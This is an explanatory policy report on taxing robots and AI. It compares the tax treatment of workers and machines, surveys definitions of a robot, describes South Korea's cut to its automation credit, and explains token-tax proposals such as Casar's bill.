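The $50,000 worker in the earlier example costs the firm $53,825 a year, including its half of the payroll tax. Suppose a machine that does the same job costs $227,300 and lasts five years. At an interest rate of 5%, paying that price today is equivalent to paying $50,000 at the start of each of the five years, so the machine costs the same as the worker's wage.

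The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so each dollar a firm deducts saves it 21 cents. The firm deducts the worker's $53,825 every year and saves $11,303. It deducts the machine's whole price in the first year, which saves $47,733 then and nothing in the next four years. Spread over all five years at 5% interest, that saving is worth $10,500 a year, which is 21% of the machine's yearly cost of $50,000. The tax on profits therefore treats the machine and the wage alike.

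If the firm instead had to deduct a fifth of the price each year, it would deduct the same total but get most of the tax saving later. The delay would cost it about $950 a year.

| Yearly cost to the firm | Worker | Machine, immediate write-off | Machine, price deducted evenly over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before profit tax | $53,825 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit tax saved | $11,303 | $10,500 | $9,547 |
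| After profit tax | $42,522 | $39,500 | $40,453 |

With the write-off, the machine is $3,022 a year cheaper than the worker. That entire difference is the employer's $3,825 payroll tax, less the 21% of it that the firm saves by deducting it. Without the write-off, the machine would still be about $2,070 cheaper. The ordinary US schedules allow more of the deduction in the early years than an even spread does, so the real figures would differ a little.

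The interest rate matters too, because the write-off changes only when the firm gets its deduction. At 2% instead of 5%, the delay would cost about $400 a year.

### What the example leaves out

The firm sends the $3,825 to the government, but the worker may bear the cost. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) wrote that economists generally assume payroll tax falls overwhelmingly on workers, through lower take-home pay. If that is right and Congress abolished the employer's half, competition for workers would push the $50,000 wage up towards $53,825. The firm would pay as much as before and have the same reason to buy the machine.

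On this view, payroll tax makes workers poorer and may lead some to work less, but it does not encourage firms to replace them with machines. The argument is weakest for workers on the minimum wage. Their employers cannot cut their pay to offset the tax, so the tax raises the cost of hiring them.

Part of the payroll tax counts towards the worker's Social Security pension, so a worker who values that pension will see some of the tax as saving. When a machine replaces a worker, the government loses $7,650 a year in payroll tax, but it may also owe that worker a smaller pension later, in which case the yearly figure overstates its long-run loss.

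The tax deduction for interest favours the machine. If the firm borrowed the whole $227,300 at 5%, it would pay $11,365 in interest in the first year. Deducting that interest would save it $2,387 in profit tax, on top of the saving from deducting the machine's price. Tax on the lender's interest income could cancel the benefit, but much of that interest goes to retirement accounts and other holders that owe no tax on it. The law caps interest deductions at 30% of a broad measure of the firm's earnings. A firm can also borrow to pay wages, but it pays workers as they work, so it has much less to finance.

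The machine's price also includes payroll tax on the workers who built it. Suppose half of its $50,000 yearly cost goes to American labour. The manufacturer and its suppliers would have paid about $1,780 of that as employer payroll tax, which would shrink the tax difference between the worker and the machine from $3,825 to about $2,050. The price of an imported robot would include little or no US payroll tax. The price of a copy of software would include very little, because a company can sell another copy with almost no extra work.

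### How the write-off changed after Gates first spoke

Congress introduced early write-offs as a temporary stimulus. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) recounts that a 2002 law let firms deduct an extra 30% of the cost of most equipment in the first year. Congress later raised the share to 50% and, from September 2010 to the end of 2011, to 100%.

When Gates spoke to Quartz in February 2017, firms could deduct 50% of the cost of new equipment immediately and the rest over several years. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which Congress passed that December, raised the immediate share to 100% for 2018 to 2022. It was then scheduled to fall by 20 percentage points a year, reaching zero in 2027. The law also cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which made every deduction worth less.

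The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on 4 July 2025, ended the phase-out before it was complete and permanently restored the 100% write-off for equipment and software. It also extended the write-off to factory buildings. Gates's 2026 description of the rules was therefore accurate, but it would have been only half true in 2017 and even less so in early 2025. *One Big Beautiful Bill* (Gale, Page and colleagues, 2026) assesses the act as a whole.

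Economists measure the effect of such rules with a marginal effective tax rate, which is the share of a break-even investment's return that goes in tax over its life. If a machine has to earn 7.5% before tax for its investors to receive 5%, the effective rate is a third. The calculation allows for the timing of deductions and includes the tax that shareholders and lenders pay.

The table gives this rate for equipment that corporations buy with a typical mix of borrowed money and shareholders' money. The figures for 2017, 2018 and 2024 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment and the Expiring 2017 Tax Cuts* (2024). The other two come from the agency's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), which uses slightly different data.

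| Rules in force | Share written off at once | Corporate tax rate | Effective tax rate on equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 35% | 10.2% |
| 2018 | 100% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 2024 | 60% | 21% | 8.3% |
| 2025, before the new law | 40% | 21% | 10.8% |
| 2025 law | 100% | 21% | 3.3% |

The gap between tax rates on workers and machines has widened since Gates first proposed a robot tax. The effective rate on equipment has fallen by about two thirds, while the payroll tax rate has not changed. By early 2025 the equipment rate had returned to about its 2017 level, so most of the widening has happened since then.

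The effective tax rate on machines depends on how firms pay for them, which averages don't show. For equipment that a corporation buys entirely with shareholders' money, the rate fell from 20% in 2017 to 9.3% under the 2025 law. For equipment it buys entirely with borrowed money, the rate was about −43% in 2017, which means the tax system subsidised the purchase. That subsidy has since shrunk, with the rate now about −21%, because interest deductions are worth less at a 21% tax rate than at 35%. The Congressional Research Service advises caution with very large negative rates, but the gap between the tax treatment of machines and workers has clearly narrowed for machines bought wholly on credit.

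The 2025 law also cut the cost of machines by a much smaller percentage than it cut the effective tax rates. The Congressional Research Service calculated that a corporation's equipment has to earn about 19 cents a year for every dollar invested. Most of that covers wear, and the effective rate applies only to the small part that pays investors. The law reduced the 19 cents by 2.5%, or about half a cent. If the machine in the example cost $50,000 a year under the old rules, it would cost about $1,250 a year less under the new ones.

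### The 2020 estimate of taxes on labour and machines

Acemoglu and Manera, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Restrepo, of Boston University, made the best-known comparison of the two taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues defined each as a gap between what an employer or firm pays and what the worker or investor keeps:

- Tax rate on labour = 1 − (value the worker receives ÷ cost to the employer)
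- Tax rate on capital = 1 − (return investors keep ÷ return the firm earns)

For labour, they counted the full 15.3% payroll tax (both the employer's and the worker's halves) and an average income tax of about 10%, which is typical for people below the top 5% of earners. Benefits such as health insurance are untaxed, which lowers the rate, but workers value a dollar of benefits at only about 65 cents, so the calculation treats the other 35 cents as a kind of tax. The resulting rate was 25.5%, or 33.5% when they included the welfare payments that people lose by working. They did not subtract the value of the pension that workers earn by paying payroll tax, so the rate is lower for a worker who values that pension.

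For capital, they calculated separate rates for equipment, software and buildings, for different types of company, and for borrowed and shareholders' money, and averaged them. They used the tax that corporations actually paid, not the official rate, because many pay less than that. The effective rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 law. More generous write-offs accounted for about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

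The fivefold gap between the 25.5% tax rate on labour and the 5% rate on machines overstates the advantage machines have, because the two rates apply to different amounts. The labour rate applies to the whole cost of the worker, while the capital rate applies only to the return on the machine after wear. Using the paper's averages, a firm needs about $13.90 a year to cover wear on $100 of equipment and $4.40 to pay its investors. A 5% tax on the return brings the total to about $18.53. A 25.5% tax would bring it to $19.81, which is only 7% more. Taxing machines at the same rate as labour would therefore raise the cost of using a machine by about the same percentage as the employer's half of the payroll tax adds to the cost of a worker.

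The estimate for machines is out of date because it stops at the 2017 law. The Congressional Research Service figure of 3.3% for corporate equipment is a close successor, though it comes from a different model. The effective rate on off-the-shelf software changed more, falling from 20.2% to 1.8% under the 2025 law, which matters if software replaces office workers. Investment in research already had a negative rate because of a tax credit, and that rate fell from −28.5% to −47.2%.

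Other models give higher figures. The Tax Policy Center's *How Does the One Big Beautiful Bill Act Reform US International Taxation* (2026) puts the rate on physical assets for export businesses at about 7% in 2026, down from 10%. The US Treasury (2024) projected a rate of 23.3% for all business investment in 2025 under the old law. Under the same law, the Congressional Research Service put it at 14.9% for corporations and 20% for other businesses. These totals include buildings, which face much higher rates than machines. The estimated rate depends heavily on the model, but the estimates for equipment all show that the 2025 law lowered it.

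### The argument that capital is not undertaxed

Michel and analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that supports full write-offs for investment, reject the idea that the tax system undertaxes capital. Muresianu wrote in the foundation's *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* that "the tax code does not advantage automation". He and Michel both start from the point in the worked example, that firms deduct wages at once and a write-off gives machines the same treatment. They add that the tax system still treats many long-lived assets less favourably than wages. A firm has to deduct the cost of an office building, for instance, over more than three decades.

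They are right about the deduction and about commercial buildings, which face an effective rate of about 22% under the 2025 law. But a firm choosing between a clerk and a machine is not deciding whether to buy a building, so the high tax on buildings is little evidence of whether the tax system favours automation.

Watson replied to Acemoglu and his co-authors in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, written for the Tax Foundation. He distinguished the normal return on an investment, which is just enough to make it worthwhile, from the supernormal return, which is anything above that. A full write-off removes the tax on the normal return but not on the supernormal return.

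Suppose a firm spends $100 on a machine, deducts it, and saves $21 in tax. If the machine brings in $105 a year later and the interest rate is 5%, the firm has only broken even. It pays $22.05 in tax on the $105, which is worth $21 today, so the government has gained nothing. If the machine brings in $150, the tax is $31.50, worth $30 today, and the government is $9 ahead, which is 21% of the firm's gain in today's money. At the company level, the effective tax rate is therefore zero on a break-even machine and close to the full corporate rate on the gain from a very profitable one.

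This affects Gates's argument about lost revenue. In the earlier example, a robot that cost $20,000 a year saved the firm $33,825 when it replaced the worker. If the firm keeps that saving as profit, the existing corporate tax takes $7,103 of it, nearly as much as the $7,650 in lost payroll tax. That revenue does not also replace the worker's income tax, and with the $52,000 robot the corporate tax collects only $383.

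Michel also argued that the low capital rate in the 2020 paper came largely from mishandling the timing of deductions. A write-off lowers a firm's tax now and raises it later, so its payments soon after a purchase look unusually small. The Tax Foundation expects the 2025 law to have this effect on company accounts for a few years. The economist Eric Zwick had made a similar criticism in a comment published with the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. They relied partly on corporate tax payments in a given year, and Zwick worried that this missed the higher payments to come. He still thought it fairly uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital had fallen.

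The timing problem may affect the 2020 figures, but it can't explain the low rate on machines. The Congressional Research Service estimates taxes over the whole life of an investment, counting later taxes at their present value, and its rate for equipment is even lower, at 3.3%.

In Michel's broader comparison, the tax rates on labour and capital are much closer. The top federal rate on wages is 40.8%. A corporation pays 21% on its profits, and shareholders pay up to 23.8% on what remains, for a combined top rate of about 40%. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* adds that average rates on both are close to half that. But a worker on $50,000 pays far below the top rate on wages, and many shareholders pay nothing on their dividends. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that US households directly held only 37% of corporate shares in 2018, and treated the rest as exempt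 from further tax.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Labour | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, after the 2017 law | Most earners; break-even investment in equipment and software | 25.5% | 5% |
| Congressional Research Service, 2025 law | Break-even investment in corporate equipment | Not estimated | 3.3% |
| Michel, top rates | The highest earners; taxable shareholders | 40.8% | About 40% |
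| Michel, average rates | All wages; all types of investment | 17% | Mid-20s to mid-30s |

The low figures for capital measure the tax on a machine that barely pays for itself. The high figures measure what the government takes from capital as a whole, including buildings and very profitable companies. The low figures are the relevant ones for Gates's claim that taxes nudge firms towards machines, because a small change in tax could decide whether a firm buys a machine that barely pays for itself. Michel's best reply to that claim is that workers bear the payroll tax. If they do, the tax would give firms no reason to prefer machines, even if machines were taxed at almost nothing.

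The average rates matter more for revenue, and here the evidence is less favourable to Gates. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) projected for the Yale Budget Lab that rapid growth from AI could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030. They warned that the gain could be smaller if the growth went to owners of capital instead of workers. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* described projections in which federal debt ended up lowest when AI moved income from workers to capital, even though the government taxes capital income lightly. Gates expected revenue to drop, but these projections suggest that it need not if AI makes the economy grow quickly.

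### Three ways to close the gap

In the worked example, a yearly charge of $3,825 on the machine would match the employer's payroll tax. If the firm could deduct the charge, as it does payroll tax, the worker and the machine would each cost it $42,522 after tax. The government would gain revenue from every machine that firms still bought. But the law would have to define which machines the charge covers. And if workers bear the payroll tax through lower wages, the charge would favour workers over machines instead of treating them equally.

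Congress could end the immediate write-off by making firms deduct all equipment over several years again, which would not require defining a robot. Acemoglu and his colleagues saw merit in this approach and thought lower depreciation allowances could do more about excessive automation than taxes on the wealthy. Acemoglu told Brookings that the beauty of removing such distortions is that "you are leaving automation decisions in the private sector". According to Muresianu, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed ending full deductions for equipment and adding taxes on automation.

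In the example, though, ending the write-off closes only about a third of the gap, and only by treating the machine worse than the wage under the tax on profits. It would also raise the cost of tractors and hospital scanners, as well as robots. It would affect customers who pay for AI by the token only indirectly, by raising the cost of the AI company's servers.

Ending the write-off might also raise less money than it seems, because firms would still deduct the full price eventually. Zwick noted that the 2017 law's write-off changes had an official ten-year cost of less than a tenth that of its corporate rate cut. Their cost was low partly because they were temporary, so ending a permanent write-off would raise more.

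If Congress abolished the employer's half of payroll tax, the firm in the example would save $3,825 on the worker and the machine would lose its advantage, at least until wages rose. *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (Bunn and Muresiano, 2026), which opposes special taxes on AI, noted that Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Vinod Khosla had called for drastic tax cuts on workers. Abolishing the employer's half would avoid the need to classify machines, but it would apply to every worker, including the great majority whom no machine is about to replace. Social Security and Medicare would then need another source of money.

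Etzioni did not say which of these he meant when he asked Congress to "equalize" the treatment of labour and capital. He wrote in GeekWire that Congress could do it in its next session and spend the proceeds on displaced workers. A payroll tax cut raises no money, so he cannot have meant that alone. Ending the write-off would be the quickest to pass, because the older schedules are still in the tax code, but it would leave most of the gap. A yearly tax on machines at the payroll tax rate comes closest to equal treatment and fits his promise to sign the robot tax. Congress could also end the write-off and use the money to cut payroll tax, which would narrow the gap from both sides but leave less for displaced workers.

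## Deciding what counts as a robot

Before Congress could impose a payroll-style tax on machines, it would have to define which machines the tax covers. Summers's first objection to the robot tax is based on this difficulty.

Summers began by asking why Gates had singled out robots. He argued that if robots should be taxed because they take jobs, so should boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking. The same reasoning applies even to vaccines, which destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. Nobody wants to tax vaccines, so job loss alone can't justify taxing a technology.

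Summers doubted that anyone, including Congress, the Trump administration or a commission of technocrats, could distinguish what saves labour from what makes workers more productive, as a supporter of the tax could propose in order to tax only the first. Even if experts could, he doubted that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, could administer the distinction.

Summers did not explain why the distinction is so hard to draw, but his example of the word processor points to a possible reason. If the program lets each typist produce twice as many documents, a firm that needs twice as many will keep all its typists, while a firm that needs the same number as before can dismiss half of them. Whether the program saves labour therefore depends on how much work the firm has, which nobody can discover by examining the program.

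The objection is weaker against a tax that doesn't attempt this distinction. Tax law already sorts business assets into rough categories, such as equipment and buildings, and treats them differently. Congress could list the taxable machines and accept that the list is arbitrary. The practical questions would then be how much automation the list leaves out and how cheaply a firm could switch to an unlisted machine.

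### Existing definitions, tried on three machines

A mechanical arm in a warehouse, a supermarket's self-checkout till and an AI program can each displace workers. The arm is bolted to the floor, runs on mains power and uses a camera to pick up and pack goods. The program is built on a language model and answers a retailer's customers.

In its February 2017 resolution the European Parliament asked the Commission to define smart robots, taking five characteristics into account:

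- The robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, and it analyses those data.
- It learns from experience and interaction (this one is optional).
- It has "at least a minor physical support".
- It adapts its behaviour and actions to its surroundings.
- It is not alive.

The warehouse arm qualifies if it adjusts its grip to each item, but an older arm that repeats one fixed motion does not, even though it may have replaced just as many packers. The till has a body and sensors but adapts to very little. The program has no body unless the server it runs on counts as a physical support, in which case every program meets the physical requirement.

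Members were thinking about liability rather than tax, and they wanted a "flexible" definition. A flexible definition is a drawback in a tax, because a firm needs to know what it will owe before it buys a machine. The register of advanced robots they proposed would be more useful to a tax authority, but only for physical machines.

Statisticians use a narrower definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its standard 8373 defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes, for use in industrial automation. Dimitropoulou (2024) explains these terms in *Robot Taxation*, a book on tax law. "Reprogrammable" means the owner can change the machine's motions without altering it physically, and "multipurpose" means the owner can adapt it to a different job, with physical alterations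 if necessary. An axis is a direction in which the machine can slide or turn.

The warehouse arm probably meets this standard, but the till and the program clearly don't. Computer-controlled machine tools have automated metalworking since the 1960s, but they also fail the standard because each does a very specific task. A firm could therefore avoid a tax on ISO robots by buying several single-purpose machines instead of one flexible arm. The tax would discourage flexible machines, but the firm would displace just as many workers.

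The standard also classifies robots by where they work. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that robotic arms make coffee for travellers at San Francisco's airport. An arm that counts as an industrial robot in a car factory would be a service robot there.

Legal scholars have tried broader definitions. Dimitropoulou compares two, both from work on civil law. Nathalie Nevejans defines a robot as a physical machine that runs on energy, acts in the real world, analyses its environment, makes decisions and learns. Andrea Bertolini's definition allows for intangible robots, such as programs, and for robots that work under a person's direct control. It covers all three test machines, but it also seems to cover Summers's word processor.

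*Do robots dream of paying taxes?* (Christie, 2021), a paper for Bruegel, recommends "a measure of anthropomorphism", meaning that a program counts as a robot if it does a recognisably human job. A searchable database would not be a robot, but a neural network that screens mortgage applications or a virtual help desk might be. Christie would not tax a household's washing machine or a robotic arm that sells drinks, the latter because it causes no massive shift in the workforce. This test comes closer to what worries Gates. But a firm could split the help desk's job among a database, an online form and a few automatic rules, none of which closely resembles a human worker.

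California lawmakers have written two definitions. The existing one, quoted in a State Senate committee analysis, defines an "automated decision system" as software that issues a score, classification or similar output, is used to "assist or replace" human judgement, and materially affects people. It excludes spam filters, calculators and databases. Because the definition includes both assisting and replacing, officials don't have to draw the distinction that Summers thought impossible. But a tax based on it would cover many of the helpful uses of AI that Gates wants to spare. The retailer's program would probably qualify when it decides on a refund, but not when it gives the shop's opening hours.

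San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, began with a resolution on humanoid robots in August 2026. TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) reported that by September the county's supervisors had backed a wider permit scheme. The scheme covers robots that run on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, use cameras or sensors, and operate with some autonomy in spaces open to workers or the public. The county was worried about battery fires as well as jobs, so the scheme does not cover mains-powered warehouse arms. Final adoption was still pending in mid-September.

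| Definition | Warehouse arm | Self-checkout till | Customer-service program |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2017 | Yes, if it adapts to each item | Probably not | No |
| ISO industrial robot | Yes, if packing counts as industrial automation | No | No |
| Nevejans | Only if it learns | No | No |
| Bertolini | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christie | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| California, automated decision systems | No | No | Only for decisions that materially affect people |
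| San Mateo County | No | No | No |

Only Bertolini's definition clearly covers the self-checkout till. The till does very little, because the customer does the scanning and packing that a cashier used to do. Boarding-pass kiosks work the same way. A definition based on what a machine can do tends to miss machines that displace staff by shifting the work to customers.

In *Taxing Robots* (2022), the law professors de la Feria and Grau Ruiz called defining a robot for tax "a nearly insurmountable task", partly because it is hard to measure the work that a robot has replaced. Dimitropoulou concluded that a special tax on robot-like equipment would be hard to apply, and that the idea should instead prompt a broader reform of business taxes. The three test machines suggest, more narrowly, that a government could tax industrial robots, which the industry already defines and counts, but that such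 a tax would miss the office software that Gates now expects to displace people first. A definition broad enough to include that software would also cover much of what is on an ordinary office computer.

### Tax designs that try to avoid the definition

A government could avoid defining a robot by taxing the effects of automation or by using figures that firms already report. These designs differ most in how they treat a new firm that never employed anyone.

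| Design | What the tax authority must observe | What a new firm with no staff would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for each displaced worker | Who lost work, and whether a machine was the reason | Nothing |
| Charge on profit that is high relative to payroll | The firm's profit and payroll | Tax on its whole profit |
| Unit of labour | How much human work the machine does | The same as an established firm |
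| Smaller tax break for automation equipment | What the firm bought and what it cost | The same as an established firm, if it buys the equipment |

In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, Etzioni (2026) imagined an AI model that "quietly retires a 40-person customer center". If each worker earned $50,000, the lost payroll tax would be $306,000 a year, and a government could charge the firm that amount. It would also have to decide how many years the firm should pay for jobs that no longer exist.

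San Mateo's scheme requires a firm, for each worker replaced by a robot, to find the worker another job at equal or better pay, give 60 days' notice and severance, or pay a fee into a retraining fund. The county needs its definition of a robot to determine whether a robot replaced the worker.

Even without a tax, it is difficult to establish whether technology caused a layoff. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, policymakers lack reliable data on when technology contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes, and employers who give notice of mass layoffs don't have to say whether AI was a reason. A 2026 bill, SB 951, would require them to say so. It would also require notice when a firm stops hiring because of technology, according to *Senate Bill 951 (Reyes)* (2026) by RCRC, an association of rural counties. RCRC opposed the bill unless the legislature exempted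 public agencies.

Such notices could reveal some of the jobs that Etzioni says "never get posted". But a firm that owed money for each notice would have good reason to blame weak sales instead. It could also wait for people to leave. If 15% of its staff quit each year and it replaced none of them, its workforce would halve in a little over four years without any dismissals. Christie also points out that a firm's total headcount may rise while a whole group of its employees loses work. A charge on net job losses would collect nothing from a firm that dismissed 40 clerks and hired 50 engineers.

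The most serious gap concerns new firms. A rival that opens with a program and no clerks has displaced nobody, so it pays nothing, which gives it an advantage of up to $306,000 a year over the established firm. If it then takes the established firm's customers, the 40 clerks still lose their jobs, and neither firm owes the charge. Employers might also hesitate to hire people if every job could later bring a tax bill.

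A charge tied to profit and payroll would not require the government to define a robot. It would tax a firm's profit above a set multiple of its payroll, on the theory that a firm with high profits and few employees is probably automated. Firms already report both figures on their tax returns.

Suppose a firm pays 60 people $50,000 a year each, for a payroll of $3 million, and makes a profit of $1.5 million. It replaces 40 of them with an AI service that costs $500,000 a year. Those 40 workers had cost $2,153,000 a year, including the employer's payroll tax, so profit rises to $3,153,000 while payroll falls to $1 million. Under a 10% tax on profit in excess of payroll, the firm would have owed nothing before the change and would owe $215,300 after it. A new firm with no payroll would owe 10% of all its profit.

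The charge would also apply to firms that have automated nothing, such as a landlord or a drug company whose income comes from one patent. If competition forced the firm in the example to pass its whole saving on to customers, its profit would stay at $1.5 million and the tax would drop to $50,000, even though the firm would still have shed the same 40 workers.

A firm can improve its ratio of profit to payroll without adding jobs overall. It can book profit abroad, or buy a cleaning company and count the cleaners' wages as its own. Its owners can pay themselves larger salaries, which raises payroll and lowers profit. The charge could also hit a firm that outsources its cleaning, because its payroll falls even though people still do the work.

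Gates wants the same payroll tax on a unit of labour whether a person or a machine supplies it. To apply this to the customer centre, the tax authority would have to decide how much work one clerk does. If it settled on 10,000 enquiries a year, a program that answered 400,000 would be doing the work of 40 clerks and would owe $306,000. A new firm would owe the same, and nobody would have to decide whether the program is a robot.

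Setting that number is the hard part. If clerks who draft their replies with AI could each answer 20,000 enquiries, the program would be doing the work of only 20 people and would owe half as much. If the authority kept the old figure, the firm would pay tax on 40 clerks when a rival with human staff needed only 20. Machines also do a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as answering trivial questions at three in the morning. The rule would also apply to existing technology, taxing a spreadsheet for the clerks who would otherwise have done its sums by hand. Gates would therefore need to choose a starting date or a list of occupations, and the list would raise Summers's question again.

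Dimitropoulou examined a similar idea, a tax on the hypothetical salary of the worker a robot replaces, and rejected it, partly because that salary is larger than the employer's benefit from the replacement. In the earlier example, the $52,000 robot saved its owner only $1,825 a year, but the tax would apply to a hypothetical salary of $50,000.

A firm could also eliminate the units, which is the same problem as with self-checkout. If the retailer lets customers change their own delivery dates on its website, there are no longer any enquiries about those changes to count.

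To administer a smaller tax break for automation equipment, the tax authority needs only an invoice and a list of equipment. A new firm gets no special advantage, because the tax depends on what a firm buys rather than whom it used to employ. But the smaller break only indirectly affects a retailer that pays for AI by the token, and drawing up the list brings back part of the problem of defining a robot.

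### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea has tried the last of these designs. Companies there had been able to subtract between 3% and 7% of their investment in automation equipment from their corporate tax bill. In August 2017 President Moon Jae-in's government announced that it would reduce this credit, and the change took effect in 2018. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, described the reduction as a first move that might help slow automation.

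| Size of firm | Credit before | Credit after |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 3% | 1% |
| Mid-sized | 5% | 3% |
| Small | 7% | 7% |

These rates come from The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025), an opinion piece against robot taxes. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that also opposes them, says instead that the credit for large firms fell from 7% to 3%. The newspaper's figures are more likely to be right because they fit Yoon's range of 3% to 7% and match a 2017 report by the marketing publication WARC that the government proposed cuts of up to two percentage points. ITIF may have mistaken the two ends of the old range for the rates before and after the reform.

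If a large firm bought the $227,300 machine from the earlier example, its credit would fall from $6,819 to $2,273. Over the machine's five-year life, that loss is equivalent to about $1,000 a year, roughly a third of the machine's $3,022 advantage over the worker under US rules.

Within days of the announcement, Robotics and Automation News (2017) wrote that South Korea had become the first country to introduce a robot tax, adding in the same sentence that "at least its government looks as if it's about to". An industry source quoted by WARC said the measure was not a direct tax on robots but could be seen as a similar kind of policy. The name "robot tax" is literally wrong, because no firm owes anything for having a robot, small firms lost nothing, and a large firm that buys automation equipment still gets a 1% subsidy.

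Economists still have a reason to call the reform a robot tax, although "quasi-robot tax" is more accurate. Withdrawing $4,546 of credit raises the cost of the machine by as much as a $4,546 tax would, so it should have the same effect on a firm deciding whether to buy. For this reason, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues wrote in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (2025) that the reform "resembles a robot tax", and they used it to study how firms respond.

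The Korean credit also counts against Summers's claim about administration. South Korea could cut the tax break for automation equipment without inventing a new category, because it had already identified such equipment to subsidise it. But firms have an incentive to show that their machines qualify for a credit, whereas a tax would lead them to argue the opposite. The incentive to disclose lasts only while some credit remains, and South Korea's large firms had just one percentage point of credit left.

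## How a token tax would work and where it could fail

AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, so a government could tax tokens without defining a robot. It would still have to check the companies' counts, decide whether to tax the number of tokens or their price, and collect from firms that run models themselves or buy from abroad. Etzioni thinks the government could not collect from those firms and that token counts measure the wrong thing.

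### From meter to payment

The AI company logs how many tokens the model reads and writes for each customer, multiplies each count by its price and sends a bill. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that US businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, according to figures from the corporate spending platform Ramp. At that price, the contract summary in the earlier example, at about 4,400 tokens, costs 0.3 cents. The tokens for a million such summaries would cost $2,992, and a 3% tax would add about $90.

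*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) sets out a design in which an AI company would owe a percentage of what it bills for tokens. The cloud company whose computers run the model would keep its own count and tell the government how much tax is due. This second count is meant to stop an AI company from reporting fewer tokens to the tax authority than it billed to customers. Outside auditors also cannot see the hidden tokens that many models generate while working through a problem.

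The cloud company would first try to verify the token count without looking inside the model. If that failed, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, the AI company would have to open the model to auditors. Irwin and colleagues call the tax enforceable but concede that the first two methods are unsolved research problems, so for now auditors would need the intrusive third one. This problem matters less for a percentage tax than for a fixed charge per token, because auditors can check a percentage tax against the seller's invoices, as they do with sales tax.

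A fixed charge also depends on what counts as one token. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, said "it's hard to figure out what one token is". Different models split the same sentence differently, and a company could cut its tax by switching to longer tokens. The tax would also vary with the user's language. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) cites an estimate by the writer David Friedman that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some rarer languages 10 to 15 times as many.

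### Casar's bill

Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026 with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to the House Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax. A fourth Democrat, Ro Khanna, signed on two weeks later. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a legislation tracker's summary, lists no votes on the bill. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it.

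According to PolicyRisk, companies that develop, modify or sell access to large general-purpose models would owe the larger of two amounts:

- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens they process
- 3% of what they receive for AI services, plus the value of certain dealings with related companies

These starting rates apply while a measure of unemployment called U-4 is at or below 5%, and they rise when it goes higher. U-4 counts the unemployed and people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. The tax would start a year after the bill became law, with exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses.

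At its starting rates, the best-known token tax is mostly a 3% tax on AI revenue. A company that sold $1 billion of tokens and nothing else would owe $20 million by the first calculation and $30 million by the second, so it would pay $30 million. The token calculation produces the larger amount only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its sales, which could happen if it gave many away through a free chatbot. But free tokens might not count, because the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the tokens that companies "sell".

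Casar told the *New York Times* that he wanted two measures so that companies could not escape by redefining a token, according to an interview excerpt in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. But redefining tokens would not help a company much under his bill, which taxes their value, not their number. The revenue measure would be more useful if companies stopped selling tokens altogether. Roytburg reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wants to stop counting tokens and charge business customers only for completed work.

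In a post quoted by the news site Common Dreams, Casar also gave a reason for not relying on corporate tax, arguing that an AI tax works even if employers dismiss workers "before AI companies show a profit". In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Ramzanali, who publicly supported Casar's bill, lists the token tax among the 34 options without recommending any over the others.

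The money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for public work such as childcare, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time and come with health insurance and paid leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training each year, but Casar thinks responding to mass unemployment with training alone is like offering "swimming lessons on the Titanic". Gates, by contrast, puts retraining first among the uses for his tax.

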